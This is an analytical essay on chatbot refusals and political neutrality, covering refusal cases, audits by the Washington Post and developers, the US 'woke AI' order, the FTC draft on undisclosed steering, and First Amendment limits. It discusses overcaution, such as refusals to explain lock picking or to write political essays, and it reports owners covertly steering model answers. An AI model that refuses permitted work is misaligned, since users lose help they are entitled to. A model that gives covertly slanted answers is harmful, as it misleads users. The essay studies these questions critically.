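| A method of suicide | Supports withholding the method | No | Risk to the user | Passes | A reason and a way to reach help | Yes |
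| How to pick a lock | Against refusal | Probably not | Risk, but slight | Passes | A reason | Yes |
| How to register to vote | Against refusal without a link to an official source | Only if it serves someone's political interests | Risk of error | Passes if it covers all voters | A reason and the official source | Yes, for those who know where to look |
| What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 | Against refusal | Yes | Viewpoint | Fails if the model discusses comparable killings elsewhere | The law or official demand | Outside China, yes |
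| A protest flyer against Thailand's king | Against refusal | Yes, if the refusal enforces Thai law | Both | Fails if the model writes one against King Charles | The law or policy responsible | The user can write it |
| An essay for or against immigration | Against refusal | Only if it serves an owner or government | Viewpoint, if it covers one side | Passes if both sides get the same treatment | A reason | The user can write it |

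Refusing to help make nerve agents is the clearest case of harm reduction under these criteria. The aim is legitimate, the possible harm is enormous, and the refusal favours no party or opinion. This holds even though some of the information is public, because a model can fill the gaps between published sources. The developer must still use the least intrusive measure, so the model should explain how nerve agents affect the body and who has used them.

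They also agree about Tiananmen. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant, so Article 19(3) does not bind its government as a treaty obligation. The Guiding Principles nevertheless make it a standard for Chinese companies, and Ball and Hackemann rely on the Universal Declaration, to which nearly every government is formally committed. A Chinese developer can fairly say that Chinese law leaves it no choice at home, but that does not explain why a model that people download in Brazil should have the same restriction.

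A model's refusal to explain lock picking mostly passes the tests for abuse of power, since it suppresses no viewpoint and treats everyone alike. It is still a poor safety rule, because hardly any burglaries depend on lock picking and the instructions are easy to find. Equating this refusal with a refusal to discuss Tiananmen, and calling both censorship, obscures a useful distinction between overcaution and abuse.

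The disagreement over voter registration is mostly about facts. Suppose a model gives the wrong deadline in one answer out of 20. Some people would miss an election because they trusted it, and a short refusal with a link to the election office would protect them with very little inconvenience. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts protection of the right to vote as a legitimate aim. If a later model checks the official site and almost never makes a mistake, the same refusal is no longer justified. Developers should therefore have to review such a rule before each election. A refusal with no link is unjustified in either case, because it doesn't tell a first-time voter where to find the deadline.

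People disagree about whether a model should withhold information on suicide methods, and further evidence would only partly settle the disagreement. Article 19(3) allows restrictions for public health, and a person in crisis may not look elsewhere for an answer that the model withholds. Evidence could show how often a refusal gains time and how often it drives someone away from a conversation that was helping, but those who think a competent adult has a right to such information would still consider the refusal paternalistic, even if it saves lives. Both groups should be able to agree that the model ought to keep talking to the person, and that it should write an essay in favour of assisted dying for anyone who asks.

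The flyer against Thailand's king is a difficult case because the danger to the user comes from the censor, who could imprison a user in Bangkok. But the user's own safety is not among the aims in Article 19(3), and it would be perverse to let a government justify silencing its critics by pointing out that it jails them. The UN Human Rights Committee considers heads of state legitimately subject to criticism and expresses concern about laws against insulting them. A developer worried about the user could take the less intrusive option and have the model write the flyer with a warning about the law.

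Some people would still refuse because they think a company should not give someone a document that could lead to years in prison. Others think protesters are entitled to take that risk. This disagreement is about values, but whether the user is in Thailand and whether the developer acted under Thai pressure are questions of fact. Ball and Hackemann's criterion depends on the second question, which perhaps only the company can answer.

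A model that declines to write an essay for either side of the immigration debate passes the symmetry test but fails Article 19(3), because an ordinary essay does not threaten public order. Whether this matters depends on whether the developer of a general chatbot has a duty to help people with politics or may stay out of it, as a shop may decline to display election posters. People also disagree about whether the two sides deserve equal treatment, and someone who regards opposition to immigration as bigotry will not accept that the two essays carry the same risk. Swapping the prompts would show which assumption the developer had made, but it cannot settle that disagreement.

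Two articles show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. In 2025, Gizmodo asked five chatbots for a chant against raids by ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, and described the response as "a deluge of defiance". It then asked for a chant in support of ICE. Grok, Gemini and Meta AI wrote one, but Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT refused. The request supporting ICE differed in more than the side it took, because it asked for an "anti-protest chant". ChatGPT might therefore have been declining to side against protesters, whatever their cause, rather than showing a slant on ICE. A better test would use requests for chants for and against the raids in otherwise identical words, and repeat each one many times.

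### Who applies the test

A critic can object that these criteria only shift power to whoever decides what counts as necessary or which swaps are fair, since they can approve the refusals they like. Ball and Hackemann partly concede this when they write that scientists' own social and cultural background will influence how they judge unclear cases.

The objection applies to courts and newspapers too, and people usually respond by dividing the power to judge rather than abolishing it. The UN Human Rights Committee does this by refusing governments a "margin of appreciation", the leeway to decide for themselves whether a restriction was necessary. The government has to supply specific evidence of the threat, and the Committee then makes its own assessment. Developers could face the same burden. A company that wants its model to refuse toxicology questions would have to show what misuse it found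 and why a narrower rule would not work.

Some of the criteria also require less judgment than others. Anyone with access to a model can swap names in a prompt and publish the results for others to check, and any user can see whether a refusal came with a reason. Judging whether a restriction is necessary requires evidence about misuse that developers mostly keep private. An auditor checking whether a restriction serves a powerful few may need the instructions to annotators, the preference data and a record of government demands. Applying all the criteria independently therefore requires access to documents as well as the finished model.

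It also needs money that the companies do not control. The Oversight Board is an imperfect example. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust whose trustees are separate from the company. The Board gave Meta's model the same tests as the others and commissioned an outside review of the research. But its binding decisions concern posts on Meta's platforms, so Anthropic and DeepSeek do not have to act if it finds one of their refusals unjustified.

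Publicity sometimes changes what a model refuses, even when the tester has no legal power. In its first tests of Grok 4 Fast, SpeechMap found that the model complied with only about 78% of requests, while xAI's models usually complied with over 90%. After SpeechMap published the result, xAI changed the system prompt and asked for a retest, in which the two versions of the model complied with 94.1% and 97.9% of requests. This is encouraging for anyone who wants outsiders to influence refusals, but it also shows how developers can end up aiming for whatever the tester values. SpeechMap treats more compliance as better, but a public-health agency might design a test that rewards caution.

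Scores for willingness to answer can also miss control over the content of the answers. The Future of Free Speech gave Grok 4 a perfect score for what it calls free-speech culture. In the same year, the New York Times found that xAI's instructions had shifted Grok's political answers. A model that never refuses can still give answers that serve its owner's interests, so auditors also have to compare their substance.

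No existing body combines access to training records, secure funding and authority over all the main developers. The UN Human Rights Committee examines states, not companies. A national regulator could obtain the records, but in a country like China it would be the censor. Until such a body exists, a reasonable substitute is to have several auditors with openly different values test the same models. If a free-speech group and a public-health body both condemn a refusal, the developer cannot easily dismiss the finding as bias. If they disagree, publishing their reasons would at least show users whether the dispute is about evidence or about what people should be free to ask.

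## Whether political neutrality is a way out

If people can't agree on who should judge a model's politics, a developer might hope to train a model that has none. Users and governments both ask for neutral chatbots, but they use "neutral" in at least three ways.

A model can be neutral by taking no side, so that it keeps any view of its own out of the answer or declines to answer at all. It can be neutral by presenting each side fairly, so that people on every side would accept its account of what they think. Or it can follow the evidence wherever it leads, even when that means telling one side that it is wrong. A model often cannot do all three at once:

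| Request | Taking no side | Presenting each side fairly | Following the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Declines to say | Explains both camps' arguments with equal care | Answers no |
| Should the state execute murderers? | Declines to say | Gives the best arguments for and against | Reports what researchers know about deterrence and wrongful convictions, which doesn't settle the question |
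| Write a speech for higher taxes on the rich | Declines, as it would for any party | Writes it, and would write the opposite speech equally well | Writes it without false claims, even if that makes it less rousing |

Most people would want a plain answer about vaccines, even though it takes one side in a dispute that has become political in the United States. Evidence can't settle whether the death penalty is right, because no study can show how much retribution is worth. A developer therefore needs different kinds of neutrality for different questions, and someone must first decide which kind each question needs. Coyne's scheme for dividing decisions among designers, experts and the public had the same problem.

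Presenting each side fairly also requires somebody to choose which sides to include. A chatbot that explains health policy by giving the Democratic and Republican positions leaves out people who want the state to run every hospital and people who want it to run none. Including every position would make the answer unreadable.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as the absence of bias and argue that no AI system can achieve it. People judge bias from their own perspective, so an answer that looks balanced to one reader looks slanted to another. Even if everyone agreed on a standard, biases would still enter through the training data, the algorithms and the model's exchanges with its users. For example, a model that writes about migration has to call people "illegal", "undocumented" or something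 else, and each choice will strike some readers as partisan. If it copies the user's word, it is deferring to the user.

Fisher and colleagues also deny that neutrality is always desirable. Few people, for example, would want a history chatbot to stay neutral on whether slavery was wrong.

The paper argues that developers can still approximate neutrality. It draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight techniques at three levels. The output level concerns a single answer, where a model might refuse or describe several reasonable views. The system level concerns all of one model's answers taken together, so a model that writes campaign speeches for every party could count as balanced even though each speech is one-sided. The ecosystem level covers all the models in use, so a conservative chatbot and a liberal one might offset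 each other.

The argument is convincing against any company that advertises a perfectly neutral model. The advice to approximate neutrality is hard to put into practice, because it assumes a developer can tell which of two models is more neutral. For example, refusing questions about abortion keeps a model from taking a side, but also from presenting each side fairly.

Failing to approximate neutrality has a downside, though, because a biased chatbot can sway even people who start on the other side. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment in which Fisher, Reinecke and others had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a version of ChatGPT that was unaltered, had a liberal bias or had a conservative bias. Members of both parties who talked to a biased version were more likely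 to lean towards its views than people who used the unaltered one.

### What the audits count as even-handed

In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
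|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and it gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, also leaned left far more often than right. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left more often. These results are from mid-2026, and the developers have since replaced several of the models.

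The Post's test measures whether a model presents each side. Gemini did best, presenting both sides in 93% of its answers. It was also the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, which was that doing so could strengthen the economy. Someone who thinks wars of conquest are plainly wrong will count this against Gemini. The Decoder objects more generally that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could score better only by treating facts or rights as matters of opinion.

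That objection applies to some questions more than others. It does not explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek gave arguments only against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Popular support does not make a position right, and matching the majority would be another standard. But when thoughtful people disagree about values and evidence can't settle the disagreement, an answer that gives only one side's arguments is hard to defend as following the evidence.

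Grok's answers on transgender rights were exclusively right-leaning, which matched Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone probably intervened on that topic. The suspicion is reasonable, but a match between a model's answers and its owner's views on one subject doesn't prove it.

Academic researchers have often used quizzes written for voters. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Brandl and colleagues gave popular models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish general election. The models came out centrist or left of centre, and all of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote. Brookings tested chatbots with the Political Compass, which places people on two political dimensions and has no neutral option, so a model gets no credit for taking no side. Tam's doubts about forced choices also apply here.

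*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large-scale study of how people rate AI answers, treats an answer as neutral if both sides approve of it. This standard takes the decision about what counts as neutral away from the researcher and fits the ordinary idea of a fair referee. But it would also penalize a true answer that one side dislikes, and it might reward a vague answer that offends nobody.

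The developers' own tests measure still other things. Anthropic's November 2025 test uses pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides, such as explaining why the Democratic or the Republican approach to healthcare is better. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged, and separately whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

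OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, used about 500 prompts whose wording ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI counted five faults as bias: voicing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to engage without good reason. When OpenAI applied the test to real conversations, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias.

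That estimate and the Post's 80% for a later OpenAI model can both be accurate. OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics, whereas the Post asked only political questions. A model can also do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's. For example, it could write equally good essays for either party on request but give only left-leaning arguments when someone asks an open question about the same policy.

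Both developers treat unnecessary refusals as a failing, so neither accepts refusing to answer as a general way to be neutral. That seems right for a product people use to learn about politics. But when a company writes the test, chooses the prompts and has an AI model grade the answers, it settles most of the disputed questions before the test begins.

### The order on "woke AI"

The American government has asked for neutrality too, at first as a customer. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools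 and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The order gives three examples to justify this. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first model's pictures contradicted the evidence and the second model treated races differently, and people of any politics could fairly object to both. The answer about misgendering takes a side on a moral question, though many people who approve of using a person's chosen pronouns would also find it absurd.

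The order does not rank its two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, and they can conflict. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma but names no dogma of the right. It counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of diversity, equity and inclusion. Researchers study both concepts and disagree about how much each explains differences between groups. Truth-seeking implies that a model should describe the findings to a user who asks about them, but a developer worried about violating neutrality might train its model to avoid the subject.

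The order is nonetheless more restrained than its title suggests. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. It also lets companies satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and it tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A developer could in principle sell the government a model with declared political leanings.

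The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December. It restates the neutrality principle without the phrase that singled out diversity, equity and inclusion. For every new purchase of a language model, an agency must obtain at least the acceptable-use policy; a summary of the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way for users to report biased answers. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible.

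An agency that wants more information can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the training steps that affected factual accuracy, and the results of bias tests, including those with paired prompts. Contracts should allow the agency to end the deal if a supplier refuses to correct a violation, and the executive order makes the supplier pay for removing the model. But the memorandum sets no pass mark and does not define a partisan judgment, so two agencies could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

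An agency could learn a good deal about institutional control from one item on the optional list, which covers any changes a company made to comply with regulations from a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". Under this item, a supplier might have to disclose that it had altered a model to comply with Chinese or Colorado regulations, but not with federal ones.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence*, the rules have been in force since 11 March 2026 and lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the Office extends them. Hickok (2026) criticises them for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. Agencies need to change those contracts only where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The mandate so far consists mostly of paperwork, which reduces both the threat to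 developers and the benefit to anyone who hoped for neutral models.

Federal buying rules can still affect people who never deal with the government. If maintaining separate models is expensive, a developer may train one that suits its federal customers and sell it to everybody. Ball and Hackemann fear that developers might do something similar with Chinese rules.

### Undisclosed steering as deception

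The government then turned to the private market. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, released a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft carries out a different executive order, from December 2025, which directed the agency to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

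The draft relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To establish deception, the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, explains how the agency applies this test to chatbots. The agency reasons that AI companies have told people, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what users ask, accurately, so consumers expect truthful answers. A company that secretly trains its model towards some other aim has therefore misled them, for example if the model distorts answers about history to correct what the company regards as past injustices.

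The draft does not treat ordinary hallucinations as deception, though lying about how often they happen could count. According to the FTC, a company may avoid deception by describing its model's aims truthfully, if it makes clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those consumers asked for or would expect. A line buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

There is a serious case for this approach. Somebody who asks a chatbot a single question has nothing to compare the answer with, so political bias is harder to recognise there than in a partisan newspaper. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment submitted to the FTC, argues that the integrity of AI answers is a consumer-protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance. The experiment at the University of Washington suggests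 that a steered chatbot can change people's political decisions. Unlike most proposals for holding developers to account, this one would come from an agency that can already investigate companies.

The theory would also apply to owners on the right if the FTC enforced it evenly. Musk has promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking" chatbot, while xAI privately told its tutors which answers about racism to mark as violations. If that guidance had given Grok a strong slant, it would be a fairly good example of undisclosed steering.

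But the draft's concern with intention produces odd results. A company might be within the law if it leaves even a very large slant from the training text alone, because it has not steered its model towards anything. If it notices the slant and trains it out, it has changed the model's answers on purpose and may have to explain itself. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that the FTC's concerns extend to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

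The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The ACLU (2026), an American civil-liberties organisation, gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men for jobs more often than women because men searched for work more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting this bias would improve the recommendations by the employer's own standard. The FTC's argument is stronger where a correction does make an answer false, as with the pictures of Vikings.

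Much of the draft is about state law. In it, the FTC suggests that Colorado's AI Act may push companies to alter their models' outputs, and argues that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the original Colorado law, which the state has since replaced, required measures against algorithmic discrimination but did not expressly require ideological bias.

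The statement was still a proposal when the consultation closed on 31 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* then listed the FTC as processing the comments. Even a final version would not directly bind anyone, because a policy statement is normally the weakest form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* explains. It would affect a company if the FTC opened an investigation based on it.

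### What *Moody v. NetChoice* implies

The main legal objection comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The states passed these laws partly because officials believed that the platforms were suppressing conservatives. The Court sent both states' cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. The government may not try to give the public a better balance of opinion by forcing a private speaker to carry views the speaker would rather leave out.

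The ACLU extends this reasoning to developers. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which content the company's models should avoid and which kinds of sources they should rely on, and the ACLU compares these choices to a platform's moderation rules. If they are editorial, an agency that punishes a company for "ideological" choices is pursuing the aim the Court ruled out. The ACLU accepts that some of what a model does is conduct rather than speech, such as screening tenants or rejecting job applicants, and that the state may forbid discrimination in such uses.

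The comparison with a feed is good but incomplete. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI judge which posts are hateful. Preference training raises a similar question. A rule in the Model Spec is somebody's decision, but a slant that emerged from thousands of annotators' comparisons, or from the training text, may not be. A company would then have a weaker claim that the slant was its own speech. But the FTC says its draft is aimed at developers who steer a model on purpose, not at unintended slants, and deliberate steering is where the claim to editorial freedom is strongest.

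The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is persuasive if a company advertises a politically neutral chatbot and secretly trains it to favour one party. It is much less persuasive if the supposed promise is only a general expectation that chatbots will be accurate, because the agency could then treat any answer it considered inaccurate as a broken promise. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the draft does not identify any consumer who was deceived. The headline recalls the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit advertisements for sugary food aimed at children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

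Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) make the more basic objection that post-training always involves choices about how a model should answer, so developers have no purely factual version of the model to distort. The evidence on training mostly supports them. A base model asked about shoplifting may reply with more questions, and one asked about abortion may argue for either side, so the FTC can't use a base model's answers as a standard of accuracy for a finished chatbot. Some answers are still false, whatever the base model would have written. The objection is therefore strong against a general search for hidden ideology, but weak if a company trained its model to get dates or election results wrong.

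### From company to state

A neutrality mandate would limit institutional control if it left both companies and officials with less power over what users read. The FTC's draft would constrain companies. But Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that it doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives", and CyberScoop found that it doesn't fully explain how the agency would decide whether a system is biased. Whoever settles these questions would gain much of the influence that companies lost.

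Officials might not need to win or even bring a case to influence a model, because a company that wants to avoid an investigation can train its model to be careful about whatever the current administration dislikes. Users would then get answers shaped by the government's preferences, which would be at least as hard to detect as a slant the company chose itself. The FTC has some protection against capture because by law no more than three of its five seats can go to one party, but only two commissioners voted on the draft, both in favour. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that public comments would help the agency write a policy that advances President Trump's goals for American dominance in AI.

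A future administration could use the same theory for opposite ends, for example by deciding that a model that presents doubts about climate change has an undisclosed ideological objective. That may be why opposition came from across the political spectrum. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Public Comment re*, agree with the FTC that some state laws threaten free expression, but they object to federal regulators deciding what makes a model accurate.

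The draft is very different from China's rules for chatbots, which prescribe the values a model must uphold. An American company could keep a slant if it disclosed the slant properly, and could challenge the FTC in court. But under both, the government would have the final say on a contested answer, and the resemblance would be closer if courts deferred to the FTC.

Defeating the mandate would leave companies with the power they have now, because the same reading of the First Amendment protects an owner who wants his chatbot to repeat his opinions. Critics of the draft who stop at *Moody* explain what the government may do, but leave people who read steered answers no better off.

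### Whether disclosure would do better

Disclosure appeals to both sides because it does not require anyone to decide which answers are neutral. It is one way to comply with the executive order, and BCLP reads the FTC's draft as mainly a demand for disclosure. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher, had a similar response to the Post's results and wants companies to make their value systems clear.

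The FTC's draft would require companies to make disclosures strong enough to change what consumers expect. The ACLU warns that this open-ended standard gives the agency wide discretion, and that courts have repeatedly struck down laws requiring companies to state their views on controversial subjects. A notice such as "this model favours progressive accounts of history" would be a statement of this kind, and the company might sincerely disagree with it.

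Factual disclosure is easier to require than neutrality, and more useful. American courts have been more willing to let the government compel companies to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product than to express opinions. A company could publish its rules for political topics, its system prompts, the prompts and results of its bias tests, and the demands it has received from any government, including the US government. Outsiders could then run the same tests, or apply a different definition of neutrality to the same answers. The FTC could also act against companies whose published claims were false, without needing a new theory of what consumers expect.

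Companies can't disclose a slant they haven't found, so disclosure would work only alongside independent audits like the Post's. A company may also follow its published rules on most subjects but depart from them on one. Few people will read a specification before asking a chatbot about a tax proposal. A short notice beside the answer would reach more people, but they tend to stop noticing a warning that appears every time.

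Even so, disclosure seems better than a mandate, because mistakes do less damage. If an agency wrongly decides that an answer is biased, every user of the model may lose that answer, whereas a poorly written disclosure doesn't change the answer. Disclosure helps most when people can act on what they learn, as journalists, rival developers and large customers usually can. A pupil whose school has bought a single chatbot may learn that it leans one way and still have to use it for homework.
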